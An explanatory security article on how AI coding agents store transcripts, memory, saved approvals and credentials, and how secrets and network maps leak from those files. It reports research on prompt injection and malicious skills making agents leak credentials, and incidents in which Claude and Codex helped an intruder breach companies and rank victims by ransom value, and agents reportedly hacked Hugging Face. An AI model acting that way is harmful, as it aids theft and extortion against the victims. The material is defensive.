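# Protecting the Working Directories of AI Agents

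## Where an AI agent keeps its files

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools for reading files, running commands and calling outside services. While an agent works, it and the program around it write files, including a record of the session, notes for next time, settings, logins, downloads, drafts and reports. Many of these files stay on the disk after the task ends. They can contain working passwords and keys, descriptions of unfixed security flaws, and details of every system the agent reached. Protecting them requires knowing where they are, and a single task can leave files in three kinds of folder.

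The model itself only produces text. The program around it, which Anthropic calls the harness, gives it a set of tools. When the model's text requests a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. This repeats until the model gives an answer instead of another request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The harness writes most of the files, whether or not the model or the user has any use for them.

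### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts Claude Code and types "fix the failing tests". The steps below follow the example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Most of the file names come from *Jelajahi direktori .claude*, the Indonesian edition of Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's folders.

1. The program loads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project, and the beginning of `MEMORY.md`, which holds notes from earlier sessions. It adds the developer's prompt, with the time and the project's path, to `history.jsonl`. It also starts a transcript, `<session>.jsonl`. (JSONL is plain text with one record per line.)
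2. The model requests a run of the test suite. In manual mode the program stops and asks for approval. If the developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves that approval in `.claude/settings.local.json`. The tests run, and the transcript gains both the command and what it printed. Very large output goes into a separate file under `tool-results/`.
3. The error message mentions a function. The model requests a search for it and then the source files that contain it. The text of those files enters the transcript too.
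4. Before changing a source file, the program copies the old version into `file-history/`. Then it edits the file in place.
5. The model may need a helper script, say to reproduce the error in isolation. The script goes into a temporary folder, the scratchpad, and the program doesn't ask for approval.
6. The tests run again and pass. The model writes a closing answer, which the program records like everything else. It may also save a note for later sessions, such as how to start the test database.

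The developer wanted the source code fixed. The agent's session may also have written to seven other places, six of them outside the project folder.

### Working, state and scratch directories

The working directory is the folder where the agent works, usually a project folder. It holds the code or documents the user cares about, along with whatever the agent downloads or produces there. Claude Code can use the files in this folder and its subfolders, and files elsewhere if the user permits it.

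The state directory holds the agent program's logins, settings, history and transcripts. It is in the user's home folder (`~`) and is used for every project on the machine. Claude Code's state directory is `~/.claude`, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses `~/.codex`. File browsers on macOS and Linux normally hide both because their names start with a dot.

A scratch directory is for temporary files. Claude Code's scratchpad is in the operating system's temporary folder, and Anthropic describes its contents as intermediate results, helper scripts and drafts that don't belong in the project. The scratchpad is kept as long as the session's transcript, 30 days by default, unless the operating system clears it sooner, for instance at a restart. The command that deletes a project's stored history does not delete the scratchpad.

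Here is an abridged layout for the two programs on Linux, as their makers documented it during 2026:

```
my-repo/                        WORKING DIRECTORY
├── CLAUDE.md                   standing instructions
├── .mcp.json                   tool servers the team shares
├── .claude/
│   ├── settings.json           settings the team shares
│   └── settings.local.json     one user's saved approvals
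└── (source code, reports, downloads)

~/.claude.json                  account details, personal tool
                                servers, trusted projects

~/.claude/                      STATE DIRECTORY, Claude Code
├── .credentials.json           login
├── settings.json               settings for all projects
├── history.jsonl               every prompt the user typed
├── projects/<project>/
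│   ├── <session>.jsonl         transcript
│   ├── <session>/tool-results/ very large outputs
│   └── memory/MEMORY.md        the agent's own notes
├── file-history/<session>/     files as they were before edits
├── paste-cache/                large pasted text
└── backups/                    older copies of ~/.claude.json

/tmp/claude-<uid>/<project>/<session-id>/scratchpad/
                                SCRATCH DIRECTORY, Claude Code

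~/.codex/                       STATE DIRECTORY, Codex
├── auth.json                   login
├── config.toml                 settings
├── history.jsonl               history
├── session_index.jsonl         list of sessions
├── sessions/                   transcripts
└── rules/default.rules         command rules
```

The layout largely matches the paths that Kramer (2026) collected for the security firm SpecterOps in *Blacklight*. Blacklight is a toolkit that finds agent files on a computer, and it also covers Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI. Kramer lists `.claude.json` inside `~/.claude` as well as next to it, perhaps because the file moves when a user relocates the state directory. For Codex, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives `history.jsonl` as the example of where transcripts are saved, while Kramer lists a separate `sessions/` folder. OpenAI's *Environment variables* also puts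 sessions under `~/.codex`, so a search for Codex transcripts should cover both the file and the folder. Kramer expects names and locations to keep changing.

There are two `.claude` folders, and it is easy to check one and miss the other. The one inside the project is part of the working directory, and Anthropic advises teams to commit most of it to git, the version-control system programmers use to share code. The one in the home folder is personal.

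Makers also draw the line between work and state in different places. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its memory files in the working directory, while Claude Code keeps its automatic notes in the state directory. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the working directory as separate from `~/.openclaw`, the folder with the configuration, credentials and sessions. But the working directory is `~/.openclaw/workspace` by default, so copying the whole state directory also copies the work. OpenClaw stores each agent's login profiles and transcripts in one database file, so a user cannot hand over the file with the transcripts without handing over the logins.

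### What the files are for

Most of this material exists because a model starts each session with nothing from the last one. The transcript lets the user resume a session, in which case Claude Code reopens the old conversation and appends to it. The user can also rewind to an earlier point, or fork the session, which copies its history into a new one. The snapshots in `file-history/` let the user undo bad changes to edited files. Deleting `~/.claude/projects/` removes the automatic notes for every project and leaves the user unable to resume or rewind past sessions. Losing these would hurt somebody in the middle of a long piece of work, which helps explain why programs keep transcripts by default.

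Memory files carry less information between sessions, but they last longer. A memory file is a text file that the agent reads at the start of later sessions. People write some, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, its equivalent for other agents, and the agent writes others. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its `MEMORY.md`, whichever comes first. Its routine clean-up removes old transcripts but leaves the notes it wrote in place. OpenClaw keeps one file of notes per day and a shorter one for durable facts and decisions.

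The prompt history holds only what the user typed, so that the up-arrow key can bring back an earlier prompt. Claude Code ordinarily keeps this file until the user deletes it.

Other files spare the user from answering the same question twice. The clearest example is the login file, which holds the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) for the user's account with the model's provider. Codex stores them either in the operating system's protected credential store or as plain text in `auth.json`. OpenAI's *Authentication* tells users to treat that file like a password. To sign in on a machine without a browser, it tells them to log in on another machine and copy `auth.json` across. Because Codex needs only that file to sign in, a thief who copies it may be able to use the account too. Kramer points out that such files can contain refresh tokens, which may extend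 access after the first token expires.

Settings files save users from approving the same actions repeatedly, just as the login file saves them from signing in repeatedly. An agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading the requests. Claude Code therefore stores standing approvals as rules in these files. Anthropic documents separate files for rules that apply to one user in every project, everyone working on one project, one user in one project, or a whole organisation. The program's own file, `~/.claude.json`, also records which projects the user has decided to trust.

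The last group of settings concerns tool servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agent programs to outside tools such as databases, browsers and ticketing systems. The program at the other end is called an MCP server. The configuration file lists the servers and how to start or reach them. Many servers need a credential. Anthropic's example for the note-taking service Notion puts only the name of a variable in `.mcp.json`, and the program reads the token from the user's environment at start-up. Users do not have to follow this example, and a token can also reach the disk in other ways, chiefly through the transcript.

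Another reason to keep records is to audit what an agent did. If an agent deletes the wrong table or installs something odd, its owner will want to know which command did it and what the model had read just before. Transcripts are good evidence for this, though the same detail makes them valuable to an intruder. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, part of an open-source monitoring system, uses transcripts as its main source because they contain prompts, tool inputs and tool results in full. By default, the event stream that Claude Code can send to monitoring systems blanks out the user's prompts and leaves out tool inputs.

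### An agent can read what its user can read

An agent on a personal computer normally runs under its user's account. The operating system checks which account a program belongs to, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the command. According to Anthropic, Claude can therefore run any command that the user could run. An agent fixing a test in one folder can usually also open the user's cloud logins, private keys and unrelated projects in other folders.

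Makers limit what their agents can reach, some more strictly than others. Claude Code has permission rules that determine when it must ask the user for approval. A sandbox is stricter, because the operating system itself restricts which files and network connections a command can use. Claude Code has one, but teaching slides from UT Austin describe it as off by default, which leaves only the permission rules. Codex turns its sandbox on for local work. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access and can write only in the active workspace (plus the system's temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*). These file limits apply to writing, not reading. The cloud version of Codex runs in a separate container and cannot reach the user's own computer at all. OpenClaw's working directory is only a starting point. An earlier edition of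 OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warned that full file paths still lead elsewhere on the machine unless the user turns on sandboxing.

Claude Code does not encrypt its transcripts or prompt history, and Anthropic says the operating system's file permissions are their only protection. These permissions keep out other people's accounts but not other programs running under the same account, such as a second agent or malware. Kramer considers local agent data easier to read than browser data or most other credentials on a computer.

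File permissions do not protect an agent's files once they have left its folder or once another program hands them out. Outsiders can get to the files in four main ways. First, a web server sends the contents of one folder, its web root, to anyone who requests them, including any agent files stored there. Second, the files may be in a cloud storage bucket (a named container for files) that its owner has opened to the public or that belongs to somebody else. Third, a developer may upload a project to a public code repository, or package it for others to install, with the agent's files still inside. Fourth, when several people or agents share a machine, one of them may have permission to open another's folders.

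## How credentials end up in an agent's files

Some credentials are in an agent's files on purpose, such as the login for the model's provider. Others get there by accident, in text that the program recorded, and their owners may never find out.

### Logins, prompts and command output

The program's own login is the easiest credential to find, because the program's maker chose which file holds it. Logins are kept in `.credentials.json` and `auth.json`, and according to Anthropic, `~/.claude.json` also held Claude Code's login session in July 2026. Claude Code copies `~/.claude.json` before changing it and keeps the five newest copies, so a tool server's key deleted from the file stays in the backups until later changes push it out. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) cites research by the security firm Netwrix showing that Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Cline and Continue.dev all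 keep login tokens and API keys (passwords that one program uses with another) on disk in plain text.

Pasting a key into a prompt puts it in at least two files, the prompt history and the transcript. AI Productivity's *Claude Code Caches Session History and Secrets in Plaintext* describes a complaint on Claude Code's issue tracker that such keys stay on disk, unredacted, after the session ends. The copy in the prompt history usually outlasts the one in the transcript.

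Command output is harder to control, because it can include secrets the user never typed. Many projects keep passwords and keys in a file called `.env`. If the agent reads that file while looking for a different setting, the contents go into the transcript, as Vaughan points out. AI Productivity describes a similar case, in which a command prints the user's Amazon cloud credentials. The user may get no warning, because Anthropic classes `cat`, `head` and `grep` as read-only commands, and Claude Code normally runs them in the project folder without asking. It does ask before running a `ps` command that could print environment variables (named values, often including keys, that a shell passes to the programs it starts).

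In July 2026, Codex also saved snapshots of the user's shell, and Vaughan found that these stored API keys in plain text. Codex has a setting that limits which variables the agent's commands receive, but it had no effect on the snapshots.

### What "don't ask again" saves

When Claude Code wants to run a command that no rule covers, it shows the command and a list of options. One of them reads, for example, "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". If the user picks it, the program adds a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json`, normally at the top of the project's git repository. After two such approvals the file might look like this (the key is invented):

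```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test *)",
      "Bash(SHOP_API_KEY=\"sk-test-4471\" node deploy.js)"
    ]
  }
}
```

Bash is the shell that runs the commands. The `*` in the `npm test` rule stands for any text, so that rule covers many commands and contains no secret. The `deploy.js` rule has no `*`, so it matches only one exact command. Claude Code decides whether to ask for permission by comparing the text of a new command with its rules, so an exact-match rule has to contain the whole command, including the key.

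A Unix shell lets people set a variable for a single command by writing `NAME=value` before it, so they can put an API key in front of a command. Lakera, an AI security company, reports that permanently approving a command saves its exact text, including any `API_KEY=...` in front of it or login header inside it. Lakera found settings files containing such credentials in published software packages.

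Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes opening `settings.json` in January to fix a tool server and finding 37 saved approvals containing credentials. The credentials included cloud keys, two tokens for publishing software packages, the administrator password for a network filter and logins for eight media programs on a home network. The approvals had built up over weeks, one command at a time, and Christian had no reason to look because every command had worked. The file was also syncing to other machines.

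Current versions of Claude Code don't always save the full command. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, Haddley approved a PowerShell command in January 2026, and the saved rule was `Bash(pwsh:*)`, which contains no arguments. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 describes both exact rules and rules with a wildcard. If a command has several parts joined by `&&`, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five.

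A key placed in front of a command can still end up in the settings file. Claude Code ignores a few harmless variables when it compares commands, so a rule for `npm test *` also covers `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. It does not ignore other variables when matching allow rules, so a rule that approves the `deploy.js` command above must also cover the `SHOP_API_KEY=` part, either with a wildcard or by spelling out the key. The user can tell from the "don't ask again" option which it will be, because Anthropic says that a saved rule covers only what the option named. If the key is visible there, picking the option writes it to the settings file. Picking plain "Yes" does not, although the command still goes into the transcript.

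Anyone checking for old approvals should also look in subfolders, because before version 2.1.211, Claude Code kept the file in whichever folder the user had started it from. It still reads the files that older versions left there.

### Keys for tool servers

Many users write their tool servers' credentials directly into the configuration file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that such files in public GitHub repositories contained 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. The count is from 2025, according to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

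The other 21,891 secrets may still work. GitGuardian warns that many secrets can't be checked automatically, and that a team that fixes only those confirmed as valid will miss 46% of the critical cases. The count also leaves out every configuration file that never left its owner's computer. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), 19.2% of the valid secrets were Google API keys and 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings. A connection string usually contains the database's address, user name and password, so a thief who has one needs only a network route to the database.

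GitGuardian puts much of the blame on setup guides, which often tell users to put the key in the configuration file or on the command line. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) had already warned that these files are in predictable places, where malware can look for them, and that backup programs may copy them to cloud storage.

### Reports, code and memory files

An agent can also copy a secret into a file it writes. It may quote a configuration file in a report, put a key into a script to make it run, or save a password in its notes. These files are meant for reuse, so they tend to end up in more places than a transcript does.

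GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the public commits (saved sets of changes) that developers made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It cautions against reading this as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and publish. People who use Claude Code may also write more software that needs keys, so it's unclear how much of the problem the agent causes.

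### One password, ten copies

In an invented example, a developer asks Claude Code why last night's deployment failed. The agent opens the deployment log, which contains the line `postgres://shop:maple-4471@db.internal/orders`. The password is `maple-4471`, and no later command prints it again.

1. To test the login, the agent runs `PGPASSWORD=maple-4471 psql` with the database's address. The "don't ask again" option names the full command, and the developer picks it.
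2. The agent writes a helper script, `check_db.py`, that retries the connection every few seconds. The script contains the password.
3. It finds that the database had run out of connections, and writes a report that quotes the log line. Then it corrects the report's title, and before the edit the program saves the old version.
4. It saves the connection string in its notes for next time.

| File | Kind of folder | How the password got there | Copies |
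|---|---|---|---|
| `<session>.jsonl` | State | Log output, then the text of the test command, script, report and note | 5 |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | Working | Approved test command | 1 |
| `check_db.py` | Scratch | Helper script | 1 |
| `deploy-failure.md` | Working | Report | 1 |
| A file in `file-history/` | State | Report before the edit | 1 |
| `MEMORY.md` | State | Note for later sessions | 1 |

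That makes ten copies of the password in six files. If the developer notices the password in the report and deletes it, nine copies remain, including one in an older version of the report. After 30 days the routine clean-up removes the transcript and the script, but the settings file and the note stay. The note is the worst of them because the agent loads it at the start of later sessions and may put the password into new scripts and reports.

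Anyone who finds one copy of the password can use it. Changing the password on the database makes all ten copies useless, including any the developer doesn't know about. During the clean-up, for example, Christian backed up the settings file before deleting the 37 entries, and the backup contained another copy of every credential. At the time of writing, Christian had not yet changed the credentials.

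Secrets also appear to be heavily duplicated on real machines. GitGuardian analysed data that the malicious program Shai-Hulud 2 had stolen from 6,943 machines, and found 33,185 different secrets that occurred 294,842 times in total, or about nine times each on average. This is only a rough guide to what is on a developer's laptop, because some of the repeats were probably the same secret on several machines, and 59% of the machines were automated build servers.

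### Tests on OpenClaw and similar agents

OpenClaw and similar agents run continuously, with access to the user's files, logins and messages. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested how easily such agents leak credentials or follow an attacker's instructions. They wrote 406 tasks in 24 categories and ran them with five models on each of three programs: OpenClaw, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, and SeClaw, a variant with extra defences.

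Each task ran in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the agent's normal surroundings. The researchers planted fake credentials there, each with a unique random ending, and gave the agent an instruction from an honest user. Afterwards a program searched for the fake credentials in nine places:

- the agent's reply
- outgoing messages
- calls to a simulated set of Google services
- memory files
- the log of the gateway (the part of the agent program that is always running)
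- configuration files
- other files in the workspace
- data sent to other services through webhooks
- the output of scheduled jobs

An exact match counted as a leak, so no human or model had to judge it. For tasks about tampered memory or hidden instructions, the program instead checked whether the attack had changed what the agent did.

This table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the five models. A skill is an agent add-on made of written instructions and often some scripts.

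| What the tasks tested | Tasks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 100 | 68.0 | 64.2 | 24.8 |
| Tampered or leaky memory and settings | 60 | 55.7 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| Credentials leaking through messages, logs and files | 146 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 30.5 |
| Hidden instructions in documents | 100 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 45.0 |
| All tasks | 406 | 53.5 | 51.7 | 34.9 |

In several of the categories, credentials leak without an attacker. In one, the user asks the agent to debug a connection and note what it learns for later. The agent saves the password with its other notes, then reveals it in a later session when asked a harmless question. In another, the gateway hides credentials on the screen but writes them in full to its log. When the user later asks what the agent has been doing, the agent reads the log and repeats the credentials.

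Ten tasks involve agents that share a workspace. One agent reviews the full configuration, as its user asked, and writes the result, including the credentials, to a shared file. A second agent, started later for a different task, reads that file at startup and now has the credentials too. The file doesn't label them as belonging to somebody else's task. SeClaw separates the context of different tasks. In this category and the one for leaks between tasks in a single conversation, attacks succeeded 14 percentage points less often on SeClaw than on OpenClaw.

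The model affected attack success as much as the agent program did. In the 146 tasks on leaking credentials, attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 67.8% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 8.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. On SeClaw, the rate for GPT-5.4 fell to 14.4%, but the rates for Opus and both Gemini models rose. Niu and colleagues attribute reversals of this kind to SeClaw's more structured tools. A model writing free text can leave a password out, but a tool with a required field pushes it to fill in the real value. Some attacks don't involve the model at all. Those using skills with malicious code that ran inside the gateway succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, but never on SeClaw, which does not load such code.

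Attack success rates miss some leaks. The researchers also scored each credential task from 0 to 1, where 1 means that nothing leaked, and gave database passwords more weight than chat tokens. Opus averaged only 0.67 on OpenClaw. Its attack success rate there was 8.2%, which can explain at most 0.08 of the missing 0.33, so most of the loss came from tasks that did not count as successful attacks. On SeClaw, its score rose to 0.94 even though the attack success rate also rose, to 17.1%. The score is probably the better guide for somebody worried about passwords on disk.

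The researchers designed the tasks to expose failures, so these figures don't estimate how often agents leak credentials in ordinary use. They also tested versions of OpenClaw and NemoClaw from March 2026. The study is better evidence that these routes work than of how much they matter in practice.

### Skills that print their keys

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026. The researchers searched the skills' instructions and code and narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container with fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the material that the skill had to read. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills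 that had behaved suspiciously.

They confirmed problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. If the sample is representative, that means about 5,200 skills on the whole marketplace. In 83 cases the skill was malicious. The other 437 were careless, and these are the causes:

| Cause in careless skills | Issues | Skills (some have several causes) |
|---|---|---|
| Printing credentials, mostly in leftover debugging output | 1,007 | 352 |
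| Writing credentials directly into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passing credentials on the command line or in web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving credentials in temporary files, caches or command history | 5 | 5 |

Programmers commonly print values to debug a program, and they often forget to remove the line. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token. When a person runs such a script, the output appears in a terminal, but an agent program passes it to the model, and Claude Code also writes it to the transcript. The five issues in the last row therefore undercount the credentials that reach the disk, since many of the 1,007 printed ones would get there too. In one of the five, a skill wrote a private software-signing key to `/tmp`, a folder that other accounts on the machine can usually read.

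Chen and colleagues seem to overstate how many skills leak credentials in normal execution, which they put at 466 of 520. By their own classification, 237 of the careless skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and counted as vulnerable because they leaked when the researchers added hostile instructions. Chen and colleagues also report signs of AI-assisted programming in 72% of the cases with credentials written into the skill. Without the same figure for skills that didn't have this problem, the 72% figure doesn't show that AI assistance made it more common.

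After the researchers reported the problems, SkillsMP removed the malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where credentials were written into the skill. As with the database password, deleting the original did not remove the copies, and the same credentials were still in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a project that other people keep.

### Credentials the agent needs and credentials it comes across

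The same transcript can contain a credential the agent needs, such as the login for a database it queries, and one it has no use for, such as a payment key it found while looking for a port number. These two cases have different remedies.

If the agent needs the credential, the aim is to let it use the value without putting it in the text. Christian's rule is to set the variable in the shell, then run the command without the key. This keeps the key out of saved approvals, but a command can still print the variable, and in Codex the key could still end up in a shell snapshot.

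Niu and colleagues suggest a vault, with which the model would receive only a placeholder such as `${DB_PASSWORD}` and the gateway would insert the real password when an approved tool needed it. By their analysis, this would cover nine of their ten categories of credential leak, but they could not test it because none of the three programs had a vault. A credential broker goes further by having a separate service use the credential on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds it.

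If the agent doesn't need the credential, it's better to keep the agent from seeing it. Claude Code lets users block it from reading a file with a rule such as `Read(./.env)`. The rule covers Claude Code's own file tools and commands such as `cat .env`, but not a `grep` through the whole folder or a Python script that opens the file. For those, Anthropic recommends the sandbox, which applies to every program the agent starts. If a deployment tool prints the password in its log, a rule about `.env` doesn't help, and somebody has to fix the tool.

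The invented agent found the password `maple-4471` in a log and then began using it. Its owner should remove the password from the log. If the agent has to test database connections, it should get its own login, with few permissions, that the owner can cancel without breaking the shop.

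## What findings and maps of reached systems reveal

Changing the invented shop's database password makes all ten copies of it useless, but the files that held those copies also contain information that stays true. They record that the orders database is at `db.internal`, that the developer's machine can reach it, and that the database has run out of connections at least once.

A finding is a recorded weakness or result, such as an unpatched flaw in a login page or a test showing that a junior account can read the payroll. A map of reached systems is the record of hostnames, accounts, configurations, permissions and routes that an agent builds up while it works. The map is usually an unplanned by-product, scattered through command output, notes and reports.

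The owner of a credential can often cancel it within minutes, but a finding stays useful to an intruder until somebody fixes the flaw on every affected machine. That may mean waiting for a supplier's update or for a weekend when the business can take its systems offline. A map is even harder to make useless. A company could rename its servers and rearrange its network, but few would do so because one laptop's files had leaked, so the map stays accurate until ordinary changes make it out of date.

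In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to replace the stolen credentials, close the flaw that had let the agents in, and rebuild the machines they had taken over. These steps did not erase what the agents had learned about how the company's systems were laid out. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the agents mapped the company's Kubernetes cluster (the group of machines that runs its programs) and left a public trail of their work.

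### What each kind of file tells a reader

Kramer built Blacklight partly to show that agent files are worth reading even when they contain no passwords. These are the main things a reader may learn from each kind of file:

| Files | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Logins | The user's email address, and identifiers for the organisation's accounts |
| Settings and command rules | Trusted folders, commands that run without approval, exceptions to the sandbox |
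| Tool server configuration | The databases, ticketing systems, code platforms and cloud services the agent can use, with their addresses |
| Session indexes | Session names, dates and number of messages |
| Project metadata | Repositories, recently opened files, development plans, the clients and services that matter to the user's job |
| Transcripts | What the user wanted, internal hostnames and web addresses, deployment procedures, what the agent has already tried |

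An intruder on the same computer could collect much of this without an agent, from the user's shell history, browser and code editor. Transcripts make it easier, because an agent works across many of these programs and leaves a record in one place. Investigators want transcripts for similar reasons. r3nzsec's *AI Artifacts* describes a tool for collecting them and presents prompts as useful evidence of what a user intended, pasted and asked during an incident.

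Kramer also argues that scanning a network or trying a login can set off an alarm, so an intruder gains by first learning which attempts are worth the risk. Blacklight's quietest module lists the agents on the machine and suggests up to three transcripts for each, based on size and date, without opening any agent files. In a company with hundreds of laptops, an intruder could use the session indexes alone to decide whose machine to examine first.

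A collection of files can reveal information that is not in any one of them, which is called the aggregation effect. Each file in an agent's working directory may give someone's identity, recent activity or settings, but together the files can show who the user is, what they are working on, which systems they can access and how closely anyone supervises the agent.

Kramer tried the toolkit on personal computers and describes what the files can contain, but does not measure how often they contain it. The built-in search for secrets also produces many false alarms. Blacklight is therefore good evidence about the kinds of information to look for, but weak evidence about how much of it is on a typical laptop.

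### Five lines that make a route

Take an invented wholesaler where a developer has used Claude Code for some months. Somebody obtains a copy of the developer's files, which include these five lines:

| | Line | File | What it says by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `some customer addresses in orders-db look wrong, can you check?` | `history.jsonl` | A database holds customers' addresses |
| 2 | `Suppliers upload their stock lists to build-2.` | `MEMORY.md` | Outsiders send files to a machine called build-2 |
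| 3 | `build-2: security update moved to January` | `maintenance.md` | One machine is late for an update |
| 4 | `build-2 -> orders-db: connected` | `<session>.jsonl` | A connection test succeeded |
| 5 | `stock_export: may read all tables` | A file in `tool-results/` | The account for the stock export has broad permissions |

Line 3 is a finding, and the other four are parts of a map. Colleagues might say any of the five aloud in an open office. None contains a password, so a secret scanner (a program that searches files for text resembling keys) would not flag them.

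Together, the lines describe a way in. People outside the company can reach build-2, which will have a known weakness until January. Build-2 has a connection to the orders database, and if the stock export uses that connection, its account can read every table, including the customers' addresses. The reader still has to work out how to get past build-2, but now knows which machine to try, what can be reached from it and how long the weakness will last. Without the lines, the reader might have to examine every machine the company has on the internet.

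All five lines would still be true if the company changed the export account's password. Installing the update would close this route, at least until somebody found another flaw in build-2. The company could also limit the export account to the stock tables, which would protect the addresses even if that happened. Deleting the lines from the developer's laptop would not affect the copy.

### The intruder who left his own files behind

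In the first half of 2026, an intruder broke into a server belonging to a friend of OALABS, a security research group, and used it to attack other companies. The friend downloaded the intruder's working directory before cleaning the server. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (2026) describes the directory's contents.

The intruder had been running Claude Code, and occasionally Codex, on the server itself, so the directory contained complete transcripts of more than 1,000 sessions, including the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning. This was too much to read by hand, so the researchers had Claude write a program to sort it. The directory also contained tools and logs documenting break-ins at 14 or more companies.

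For each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report on how the intruder got in and what the stolen data might be worth in dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. In one session it also ranked several victims by projected ransom value in a report titled "Goldmine". The intruder had presented the work as authorised security testing, and Claude and Codex together recorded only ten policy violations. The researchers found no proof that he made money from the data.

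These reports would be useful to a second criminal. If a victim replaced its passwords but did not fix the original flaw, the account of how to get in would still be accurate, and the criminal could use the ranking to decide where to start.

The intruder revealed details about himself in the same way. He had asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether somebody had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The transcripts preserved this information from ordinary work alongside the evidence of his crimes. The researchers concluded from these and other details that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa.

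The dates on the Claude folder went back months before the break-in. When OALABS put the sessions in order, the oldest turned out to belong to a software developer who had been using Claude on a rented server for website design and other harmless projects. The intruder got into that server on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February copied all of it to a machine he controlled. The researchers could date both events because the intruder had used Claude during the break-in, and Claude had recorded the activity in its session logs.

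The developer's old sessions were copied along with the installation. By June, the intruder, the friend who found him and the researchers had all had copies, though the developer hadn't chosen to share the sessions with any of them. Cancelling the login would stop the intruder from using the developer's account, but it would not remove the copies. The harm from the sessions may have been small, since most were about websites. If the developer had used the same installation to maintain a hospital's network, the sessions would have exposed a map of that network.

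Help Net Security reports that the directory also contained other stolen Claude installations in compressed archives, which suggests that taking them was routine. An intruder who only wants free use of a model needs little more than the login. Copying the whole installation is probably easier than picking out one file, but the copy includes the previous owner's work.

### What Cisco Talos pieced together

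Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied a much larger collection of files left by people using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini for attacks, fraud and security research. Hackers had accidentally exposed the material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) and CloudSEK describe other criminals who made the same mistake.

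In one case, the researchers recovered no conversation at all. They had the standing instructions and settings that somebody had written for an agent, together with the tools, logs and output. This was enough to work out a good deal:

- The person probably spoke French. The working notes were in French, and the instruction file recorded that the user dictated in French.
- The aim was to collect credentials from vulnerable websites, check that they worked and copy the code they protected. The instruction file described this process and named 13 code-hosting services.
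- The agent needed little supervision. Its permission file contained 121 pre-approved command patterns, including ones that tested stolen credentials with the services that had issued them.
- The target list had 9,180 hosts with no common industry or country, and the output files came from 54 targets.
- The person was better at running attacks than at programming. The code contained duplicated sections, wrong labels and features that did not work.

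The permission file is the most instructive item here. Saved approvals can contain passwords, as Christian discovered, but even a list without passwords can reveal its owner's job, because people approve the commands they run most. Settings and instruction files also outlast transcripts, so the researchers could still have worked out much of what they learned in this case after Claude Code's routine clean-up.

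A single memory file can also reveal details about its writer and their system. Cisco Talos found one in which a fraudster had told the agent to treat all targets as approved in advance. The fraudster claimed to be a security tester, and the wording suggested a Russian speaker. File paths in the entry showed a username and where credentials and scanning scripts were stored.

One of the workspaces appeared to belong to an honest researcher. It concerned a private programme on Bugcrowd, a company through which organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws. The instruction file listed the hosts the researcher could test, the domains that were off limits, and the payments, which ranged from $100 for a minor flaw to $1,600 for the most serious. It also required the agent to save each finding immediately, with the web requests and responses behind it. The agent had catalogued more than 40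 findings, each with evidence and a draft report.

This is good practice for someone who has to prove a flaw to a sceptical company. It also produces a folder of that company's weaknesses, with evidence for each and a price list for judging how serious they are. The folder is dangerous even if it contains no passwords, and the company may not know the folder exists. The researcher can delete the folder after sending the reports, but the flaws stay open until the company acts.

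Agent files are better evidence of what somebody wanted than of what happened. The logs of a bulk-mail operator contained drafts for a manipulative advertising campaign, and Cisco Talos could confirm that an AI had written the messages but not that anyone had sent them. On a server used for secretly mining cryptocurrency, the researchers found many conversations in Turkish, but none that directly connected the agent with the mining software. They were confident that the operator spoke Turkish, but less confident that the operator lived in Türkiye.

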